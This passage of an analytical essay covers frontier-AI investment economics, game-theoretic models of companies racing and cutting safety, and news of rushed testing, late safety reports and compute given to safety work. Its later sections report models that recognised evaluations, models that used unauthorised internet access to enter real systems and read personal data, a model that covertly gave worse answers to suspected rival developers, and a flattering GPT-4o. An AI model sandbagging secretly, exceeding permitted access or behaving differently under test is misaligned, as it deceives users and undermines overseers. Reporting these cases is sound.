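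OpenAI's planned computing costs have also grown, from $350 billion in the 2025 news article behind the projections to $856 billion in its July 2026 plan. If OpenAI can raise that much, the slowdown may come later than forecast.

### Epoch AI's model of investment and automation

Whitfill and colleagues take spending as given, but success with AI also attracts more investment. Epoch AI built a model of the world economy, *GATE* (2025), to study this. It has three parts:

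- Investment in chips, data centres and research increases effective compute.
- More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and do each of them with fewer resources.
- Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes into more AI investment.

Extra capacity costs more when the economy builds it quickly, and tasks that AI can't yet do limit total output. An imaginary planner with perfect foresight chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of consumption over time.

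In early results from Epoch AI's GATE model, investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the model's release, according to *Announcing GATE*. The default settings also gave economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls far too aggressive to be plausible. Optional settings reduce investment by making investors unsure how much AI can automate, or by making it harder for displaced workers to find other tasks.

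In *GATE*, a planner makes all the decisions, so it does not compare commercial funding with government funding. But *GATE* has another setting in which companies invest less than the planner would, because some of the benefits of their AI research go to customers and rivals. If only consumption matters, the profit motive therefore leads to too little investment in AI. It could lead to too much if faster progress also raises the risk of a disaster.

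### Whether growth in sales can sustain itself

Each company has a similar loop, in which sales of one model pay for the compute to train the next. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, finds that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's index.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that capability rises 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e, so doubling compute adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. If revenue grows tenfold with every 15 points, a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles it (10^(4.5/15) ≈ 2). A company that keeps spending the same share of its revenue on training could then pay for the next doubling of compute with the extra revenue, and keep growing without new investors.

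That is probably too optimistic, because revenue also grew as customers learned to use AI and companies served more of them with each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6×. The AI Futures Project also says capability is only one driver of revenue, and it expects Anthropic's growth to slow from about 10× a year to 5–7×.

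Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of around 3× a year as more typical of AI companies and treat Anthropic as an exception. If that growth comes with 14 points of progress a year, doubling compute raises revenue by only about 42%. Each round of reinvestment is then about half as strong as the one before, so an initial doubling of compute eventually leads to roughly four times as much compute before the effect fades. In that case, revenue can supplement investors' money but not replace it.

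Both versions may still overstate the loop. They compare revenue with capability over time, and nobody has measured what the same company would have earned in the same year with a worse model. Some of a company's extra revenue would also have gone to rivals otherwise, so they have less to spend.

Cunningham and colleagues describe this revenue loop but leave it out of their numerical estimate. They ask instead whether AI's help with research could make progress keep speeding up, even if companies added no more researchers or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires:

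return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. The paper puts it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. Each extra index point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). Anthropic's engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models had improved by 16 points. That is about 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16), a little over half the required 15%. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but the effect per point is increasing.

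The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve 10× a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

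In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of its authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the research loop with the economic one. In its simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of research in other fields. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a report by Phil Trammell on a possible limit, which is that millions of AI researchers may be unable to divide up their work and combine the results effectively.

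If the research loop became strong enough, a company could keep accelerating with the chips it already had, and sales growth would matter less to the pace of progress. Until then, the company has to keep adding compute.

### What would have happened without customers

DeepSeek is the best-known laboratory that grew without relying on sales. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had already bought thousands of Nvidia chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model. But DeepSeek used methods that American companies had developed and chips that Nvidia had designed for a large commercial market. Its success is good evidence that a laboratory can catch up without relying on sales, but weaker evidence that one could have led the field that way.

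The same caution applies to other Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026) finds that the six leading ones earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Yet on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If revenue alone set the pace, the gap would probably be wider. But Chinese companies can copy what works, and some have large profits from other businesses.

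Governments could also have paid for the pursuit of AGI. The Apollo programme cost the United States roughly $260 billion in 2020 dollars over more than a decade. OpenAI alone plans to spend about three times as much on compute and infrastructure in five years. A government might pay that much if it feared that a rival state would build AGI first, but no government is known to have offered a laboratory close to that much before ChatGPT.

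The companies also did not need sales to make them want AGI. Google DeepMind, for example, spent years working on board games and protein structures while it had little to sell. But Google's advertising profits paid for that work, and laboratories without a parent company that could fund them soon needed investors.

The long trend in training compute supports the view that commerce mostly brought forward progress that would have happened anyway. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4× to 5× a year since 2010, long before chatbots had paying customers, and Epoch AI finds about 5× a year since 2020. There was no obvious jump after ChatGPT. But the trend gets harder to pay for every year. If the cost grows 3.5× a year, it rises 150-fold in four years, and few research budgets could grow that much.

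Chip sales are better evidence that customers changed the pace. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that companies added each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5× a year from 2024. Companies seem to have bought chips much sooner than they would have without ChatGPT's success.

Suppose that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, spending had grown more slowly than 3.5× a year, while computing per dollar still improved 1.43× a year. The table gives estimates, based on the decomposition, of how many years later the models of late 2026 would have arrived.

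| Growth in spending per year | Algorithms still improve 10× a year | Algorithms still improve 3× a year | Algorithms slow down with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 years | 3.4 years | 14 years |
| 1.5× | 1.1 years | 1.8 years | 4.4 years |
| 2× | 0.7 years | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |

If spending doubled each year, for example, physical compute would grow 2.86× a year instead of 5×. On a log scale, that is 65% of the actual pace. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion, four years of progress at the actual pace would take about 6.1 years, a delay of 2.1 years.

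Without customers, governments and donors would probably have increased their spending somewhat as AI improved, but even if they had doubled it every year, they would have been spending only 16 times as much after four years. If the amount of computing a dollar buys had grown 1.43× a year, a dollar would have bought about four times as much in 2026 as in 2022. A delay of one to four years is therefore a reasonable guess. The delay could have been longer, because Nvidia would have had less reason to improve its AI chips without AI customers, or shorter if a government had suddenly decided to catch up.

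The widest gap in the table is between cases where algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows and cases where it does not. AI companies could test which is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. An easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

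The market downturn of late 2026 may provide another test. If growth in compute slows but the capabilities index keeps rising by 14 points a year, progress in algorithms depends on compute less than Whitfill and colleagues assume. Any slowdown will take time to appear, because the largest data centres take about two years to build and those already under construction will keep adding chips.

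## Why competing companies may each choose too little safety

When OpenAI or Anthropic raises money to go faster, its rivals have to speed up too or risk losing customers. One way to speed up is to spend less time making a model safe. But a company that does this may cause a disaster that hurts it as well, and it might prefer that every company take more care. Economists and AI researchers have used mathematical models of this conflict to work out what would have to be true of the market for competition to make companies cut their testing. The models cannot establish whether companies have done so.

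### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

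A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the team's loss from a rival winning instead. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − D. The follower therefore compares two payoffs:

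- letting the leader win: s × (1 − e)
- overtaking the leader: just under s − D

The follower does better by overtaking if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, the most safety it can have without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If D/e is greater than 1, the leader chooses complete safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If it chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.25 if the leader won. With enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The follower then could not win even by taking no precautions.

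The follower loses in both cases, but the threat that it might cut corners is enough to make the leader do so.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know about one another. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with their formulas, for teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
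|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

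More information also adds to the danger in this example, because a team that knows it has a close rival has more to gain from a small cut in safety than one that doesn't know how close its rivals are. However, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that making capabilities public is usually less risky than keeping them private, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. The exception is a race in which a small lead almost guarantees victory.

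### What economists expect of leaders and followers

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because the monopolist's new product would replace sales of its old one. If the old product earns $10 billion and the new one would earn $15 billion, the monopolist gains only $5 billion by introducing it, while a newcomer would gain the full $15 billion. Economists call this the replacement effect.

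The replacement effect may help explain why Google hadn't released its chatbot when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, since a chatbot could draw users away from Google's search advertising. This is an inference, and Google may also have worried about the chatbot's mistakes. The effect disappears when a rival will replace the old product anyway. The monopolist then chooses between $15 billion and whatever its rival leaves it. Anthropic is in this position with almost every model, which is one reason it replaces its own models so quickly.

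In 1979 Glenn Loury modelled a race for a patent. Each company makes one investment, which determines how likely it is to succeed at any moment, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. An extra rival makes each company less likely to win, so each invests less. But more companies are trying, so the invention arrives sooner. For example, if two companies each have a success rate of 0.2 per year, the first success takes 2.5 years on average. With four companies at a lower rate of 0.15, it takes about 1.7 years.

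Loury also found that the companies together tend to invest more than is good for society, because each counts a prize taken from a rival as a gain. A year later, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde assumed that companies pay for research as they go instead of all at once, and found that each company speeds up when a rival joins. AI companies resemble the companies in both models, since they sign contracts for compute years ahead but can also move chips into research from one month to the next.

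In a 2005 study of British companies' patents, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, a pattern called an inverted U. They argue that companies with equally good technology innovate to escape competition with each other, but that a company that is behind has less reason to innovate when competition is so intense that catching up would earn it little.

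| Theory | Leader | Follower | Crowded market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | Slow, unless a rival threatens its sales | Fast, because it has no sales to replace | Faster than a monopoly |
| Loury | Not covered, as companies start equal | Not covered | Each company invests less, but the first success comes sooner |
| Aghion and co-authors | Slow until the follower catches up | Slower as competition grows | Fast if companies are level, slower if many have fallen behind |

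The leading AI companies look most like Aghion's level competitors. Their leads are short, so no company can relax for long and few have reason to give up. All three theories therefore point towards fast progress. But none of them includes the possibility of a disaster that hurts everyone, so we can't use them to judge whether that progress is safe.

### Cheaper compute and the safety tax

A company with more compute could spend it on both safety and capability. Whether it ends up safer depends on the safety tax, the extra cost of a safe system compared with an equally capable unsafe one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled companies that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance improves a company's chance of winning a fixed prize. Three numbers govern the result:

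- α is how strongly safety responds to compute spent on it.
- β is how strongly performance responds to compute spent on it.
- θ is how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance improves. A high θ means a high safety tax.

If a company multiplies both kinds of spending by m, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of:

m^(α − θβ)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a company starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 4 to 1). Doubling its compute raises that chance to about 83% if θ is 0.5, but lowers it to about 77% if θ is 1.5. The dividing line is θ = α/β, which is 1 here.

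The same threshold applied when Jensen and colleagues modeled identical companies competing and responding to one another. More expensive compute made the outcome safer only if θ was above α/β. They checked this numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove it. The model therefore implies that as chips improve and computing gets cheaper, competition becomes more dangerous if the safety tax is high and safer if it is low. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. It could even be negative for products that sell only if they are safe, as the paper suggests of self-driving cars.

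Jensen and colleagues also studied subsidies that give one company cheaper compute than its rivals. A very large subsidy makes disaster unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured company can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely. Even subsidising the company that fears disaster most can raise the risk, because less cautious rivals may cut safety to keep up.

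This complicates the case for funding a cautious developer. Amazon and Google helped Anthropic grow, but OpenAI, Google and others can still compete with it. In the model, support on that scale could make things safer or more dangerous. The result for very large subsidies also assumes that a company wants better performance only to win. A company with paying customers would have a reason to keep improving even without rivals.

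### When a closer race or safer technology raises the risk

In Armstrong's model, the leader takes fewer safety precautions when its lead is narrower. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds a more complicated relationship. It models rival states, which can deploy a technology before they know how to use it safely, but some of the reasoning could apply to companies.

Whether a narrower gap makes the race more dangerous depends on what the follower does while it is behind. A weak or only moderately hostile follower waits and uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous. A very hostile follower that is almost as capable as the leader takes that risk while it is still behind. It takes less risk if it catches up, because it no longer has to cut corners to have a chance of winning.

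The model also shows how better safety technology can make a disaster more likely. In an invented example, a company can release a limited AI system with a 2% chance of causing a disaster or a more powerful one with a 20% chance. It chooses the limited one. Researchers then reduce the powerful system's risk to 8%, and the company decides that the extra sales now justify releasing it. The chance of disaster rises from 2% to 8%, even though the powerful system has become much safer. If the researchers had reduced its risk to 1%, the switch would have made everyone safer.

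This effect, called risk compensation, occurs only when companies are holding back their riskiest technology. If the company had already been selling the powerful model, the same research would have cut the danger from 20% to 8%.

### What changes when companies can respond to each other

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, whereas AI companies can watch a rival's releases and change their plans. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked whether this ability would let two companies that care only about profit slow down together.

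In the model, each company can advance its AI's capability at any speed from zero to a maximum, and can change that speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily but more slowly than that maximum. A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, a company earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

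Suppose both companies' profits grow 20% a year if they race and 5% a year if they keep to the safe pace. Racing gives them 15 percentage points of extra growth. It is worse for both of them if it also exposes them to a disaster rate above 15% a year. But one company might still gain by racing alone, because it would take business from the other. What happens depends on the level of risk:

- When the risk is low, the companies race, and they cannot keep up a joint slowdown.
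- When the risk is intermediate, they may race or slow down. Neither choice gives a company a reason to change course alone.
- When the risk is high, slowing down is stable and constant racing is not.

The companies need to believe that the risk is large to slow down, but they don't need to be altruistic. Faster safety research makes a slowdown easier to sustain, but racing can remain stable even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the companies can.

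Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy makes a slowdown harder. If a company can hide new capabilities before deploying them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information adds to the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they cannot react if a rival later speeds up or cuts corners. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the AI market on this point. For example, Anthropic's recent acceleration was hard to see without its unreleased models.

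*Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related problem. When the risk is high, each company wants to stop only if its rival does. If they cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will stop first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more pessimistic argument, in which the danger of catastrophe does not affect any competitor's decision. In a simplified version, a company expects AGI to be worth $100 billion to whichever company builds it first, but also expects every company to lose an average of $100 billion from the risk of catastrophe, no matter who builds it. The company therefore expects to break even if it builds AGI first and to lose $100 billion if it lets a rival do so. Building first is better by $100 billion, and this difference would be the same if the expected loss were ten times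 as large.

That argument works only if someone will build AGI at the same level of risk whatever the company does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes a similar assumption about countries. It argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a country cannot justify racing as the best choice whatever its opponent does.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separated two reasons for a company to go too fast. It bears only part of the danger it adds, and arriving early improves its chance of becoming the market leader. His working paper asks how much one more month of delay has to reduce the cumulative risk before a company will accept it. For a racing company, the answer is:

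N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, and r is how much less a company values a reward for each month it has to wait. κ is how much a month's head start improves its odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. Gan uses three companies, an r of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5:

3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month

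If one rule set the same pace for all three companies, none could get ahead, and a month's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by as little as 0.25%. In this example, a racing company therefore needs a risk reduction 33 times as large to justify the same delay.

Gan applied this to the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. If the rule could delay progress by no more than a year, the chance would still be 47%.

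The 18 months and the 75% come from an AI Futures Project scenario, so these figures are not forecasts. Gan also chose κ to make the companies race at the speed he had assumed, which partly builds in the prize's large role. That role is smaller when the race is less dangerous. Averaged over two methods of calculation, competition for the prize explains 65% of the extra risk when the chance of catastrophe is 75%, but only 44% when it is 25%.

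In the main scenario, two companies put 11% of their compute into research on more capable AI, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four.

If one of three companies almost stops its research, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement a common rule would bring. Raising every company's safety work from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the chance to 54%, but the companies offset part of the gain by racing faster. Publishing every research finding immediately would slow the race to the coordinated pace, because no company could get ahead, but in practice companies publish late and keep much of their research private.

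In Gan's model, companies earn nothing from customers during the race, so the model is less useful for judging the effect of sales. It leaves out the customers a company could serve with its spare chips and the later sales it could lose.

### When the problem is one of trust

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, argued that companies may be able to solve the problem by cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The paper uses a weaker definition of the problem, in which a company cuts corners because of what it expects its rivals to do and may choose differently if those expectations change.

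They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- **High trust:** companies expect each other to cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it cooperates and others don't.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by cheating on others who cooperate.
- **Shared downside:** all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

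A simple example shows how the conditions work together. The table gives a company's payoff, in invented units.

| | Rival maintains safety | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Company maintains safety | 10 | 2 |
| Company cuts safety | 8 | 4 |

If the company thinks its rival will maintain safety with probability p, it should do the same when:

10p + 2(1 − p) > 8p + 4(1 − p)

This is true if p is above one half. Here p represents trust, and the other four conditions are the four numbers in the table. If being let down hurt the company less, so that the 2 became a 3, it would only need to believe that its rival had more than a one-in-three chance of cooperating. But if the payoff from cheating were 12 instead of 8, the company would cut safety however much it trusted its rival.

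The earlier rough estimate of what a delay would cost Anthropic rests on a guess that the company would lose five times as many sales if a rival released something better as it would if none did. If that guess is right, most of the cost would come from waiting while rivals don't.

Companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on other things. Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, but do not seem to race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and the market make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. These incentives were weaker for AI companies in 2019, and customers often cannot tell how safe a model is.

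Rivals could also offer each other something in return for cooperation. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain between countries in which the follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is very valuable, the bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower. AI companies' 2026 proposals for joint pacing depend on similar conditions.

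### Which assumptions fit the AI market

AI companies currently share the market. Many businesses buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company that falls behind can keep some of its customers until its next release. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a market divided according to how fast each developer moves. Faster developers still gain more in such a market, but losing a round is less serious. A winner-take-all model would be more realistic if recursive self-improvement let the leader keep pulling away. A company that expects this may race for the whole market even though it is divided today.

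Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead with no fixed finish. That gives them more chances to cooperate, because a company that cuts corners in one round can expect its rivals to respond in the next. But if progress became very fast, one round might decide the race, and the prospect of later rounds would no longer restrain companies.

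Safety work can slow a company down, but it can also help the company compete, because customers will sometimes pay for a more reliable model and a failure can harm the company responsible more than its rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong's model assumes a disaster affects every company equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, the setback falls on the developer that ignored precautions. This second assumption fits ordinary product failures, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw. Armstrong's assumption fits a catastrophe better, so market pressure may prevent many small failures but do little to prevent the largest ones.

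Companies also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Armstrong's teams all know the true risk. The model can be extended to see how much this matters. Suppose the follower believes that the chance of a disaster is only k times the true chance. The same comparison of payoffs as before then gives the leader's safety as:

s = D/e − (1 − k)/k

A leader that knows the true risk can still become less safe if its rival underestimates that risk. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 when both sides know the true risk. If the follower underestimates the risk by a tenth (k = 0.9), the leader's safety falls to about 0.29. If the follower underestimates it by a sixth, the leader's safety falls to 0.2. It goes no lower, because at that level the follower could not win even if it took no precautions.

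Nobody has measured e for real companies, so it has to be inferred from market facts. If a rival's better model took half of the sales a company expected from its own, e would be about 0.5 on commercial grounds alone. It is probably lower for Google, which could rely on its advertising profits, and higher for OpenAI, which would struggle to raise money if it fell behind. It could be close to 1 for any company that expects the winner to take the whole market, or whose leaders think nobody else can be trusted with AGI.

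D is just as hard to estimate. It is the leader's lead divided by the delay that complete safety would cause. A three-month lead gives a D of 0.2 if the delay would be 15 months, and a D of 1 if it would be three. In the second case, the leader could choose complete safety without being overtaken, at any level of enmity. No company knows how long complete safety would take, or whether it is possible.

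## What competition has done to testing and safeguards

In Armstrong's model, a company with a close rival takes fewer precautions. OpenAI had a close rival in Google in the spring of 2024, and launched GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference began.

### Less time for testing

OpenAI's executives wanted to launch before the conference to take attention away from Google, the Wall Street Journal reported that September. Safety staff had nine days to run more tests than they had first planned. They worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check the results. The Washington Post had already reported that OpenAI invited staff to the launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the Post. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

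According to the Journal, a later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's safety report, published in August, rated this risk as borderline "medium". OpenAI's rules allowed it to release medium-risk models, so slower testing probably wouldn't have stopped the launch, but its staff couldn't have known that in May. If the Journal's account of the launch date is right, competition directly caused the rush.

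The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers of OpenAI's new o3 model had less than a week with it, whereas testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, an outside evaluator that had about three weeks with o3, called its evaluation time relatively short.

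Six months and one week are not quite comparable, because OpenAI also used the six months to make GPT-4 safer, and one tester's week is only part of a model's testing. The discovery two months into the GPT-4 tests is more worrying, because faster computers can repeat a known test in less time, but people still need time to think of new ones. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter schedule. They and OpenAI could both be right, since a company in a hurry has more reason to automate.

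Anthropic has also tested under time pressure. It released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 12 days after giving an early version to Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. Apollo saw no serious misbehaviour from the model, but its output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's real motives without substantial further experiments. Anthropic published this in the model's system card, its report on tests and safeguards. It also disclosed that staff working under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to fix faults in the software used to test it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit such access. The card is good evidence of haste, but it does not establish the cause, because Anthropic did not say what had set the schedule.

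Later in 2026, Anthropic told investors that a model's ability to recognise tests was a "significant limitation" on assessing its safety. According to The Indian Express, the company also said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. The two problems make each other worse. If a thorough test takes two months and a new model is ready every month, testers always have two models to examine and little time to invent tests the models won't recognise.

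Other testing failures have no clear link to competition. In 2026 an outside company's test environment gave Anthropic's models internet access that the instructions had prohibited. Four models then entered real organisations' systems without permission, during exercises that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One early model gained administrator access and read someone's personal information. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic blamed the configuration and found no sign that the models had deliberately evaded oversight. Haste may have contributed to the misconfiguration, but such mistakes also happen without it.

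### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models, and had made a similar commitment at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google told TechCrunch that it had tested the model but considered the release "experimental", and would publish a report when it made the model generally available. It began charging developers for a preview version in early April and published a six-page report in the middle of the month.

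Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the report meagre and saw a "race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, had told TechCrunch that the company was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry. Competition helps explain the early release, but it explains the late report less well, because three weeks was enough to write six pages and Google could have started sooner. Google may have given the report low priority once it had labelled the model experimental.

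OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for developers, in April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". In February, it had launched its Deep Research tool about three weeks before publishing the tool's system card. Both companies could defend their decisions with definitions, but they wrote those definitions themselves, and a model can win customers from rivals whether or not its developer calls it experimental or frontier.

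xAI waited longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a report on the model about six weeks later. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both worked for competitors, though the missing report was easy for anyone to confirm. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Without the results, outsiders could not judge those tests.

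Withholding the report doesn't appear to have hurt xAI much. On 14 July, five days after Grok 4 launched, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The department had presumably chosen the companies before the launch, so the contract was not a reward for withholding the report. But xAI had no obvious commercial reason to publish it quickly. xAI had also missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework, which suggests that both competition and weak internal procedures played a part.

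Publishing how a safeguard works can lead a developer to correct it when it serves the developer more than the public. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from the newsletter itbb, recounts that researchers found in it within hours that Fable 5 would secretly give worse answers if it classified a user as developing a rival frontier model. After critics objected, Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible to users about a day later, saying that hiding it had been "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic has long argued that it is safer for it to lead than for companies it trusts less, so it could describe slowing a rival as a safety measure, but doing so also protects its sales. Without the system card, users would have had great difficulty telling deliberate sabotage from ordinary mistakes.

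### How much computing power safety research gets

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to use over four years. That amount would not grow with the company, so the promise was much smaller than the ongoing fifth of OpenAI's computing power that many people took it to mean.

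Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 units over the next year and tripled its use each year after that. It would use 4,000 units in four years, and the team's 20 units would be 0.5% of that.

Half a dozen people told Fortune in May 2024 that the team did not receive even that much at the promised rate. They said that OpenAI repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never made clear how it would calculate the 20%. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its members across other research groups. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had much more to do.

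Leike's account makes commerce a likely cause, but there were others. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023, which can't have helped his team get resources after Altman returned. Capability researchers also compete for chips, and they might have got them even if OpenAI had sold nothing. Leike was close to the decisions and his complaint was specific, so his evidence deserves considerable weight. But OpenAI has not published how it allocated its chips, which would settle the matter.

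Anthropic has published figures for only one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development that week went to safety work, and that the share was about 12% for research driven by AI. If the total includes the AI-driven research, that research used at most half of the compute, because 12% of half is 6% of the whole. In that case, the safety share of the other research was below 6%.

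The 6% figure depends on what counts as safety work. When work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it called the estimate conservative, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could fall into this category, since it makes the model both safer and easier to sell. If Anthropic does a lot of such work, the true safety share could be well above 6%.

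A single week is also a small sample. A large training run would use enough chips to lower the safety share while it ran, even if safety researchers had as much compute as before. Anthropic itself chose the week and classified the work. Compute is a poor measure of research that depends mainly on people's time, such as reading a model's answers or designing a test.

Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If that estimate is right and the week was typical, about $360 million of that went to safety, or about 2% of Anthropic's revenue for the half-year. That is a large sum for safety research, but Anthropic spent about $16 on compute for other work for every $1 it spent on safety.

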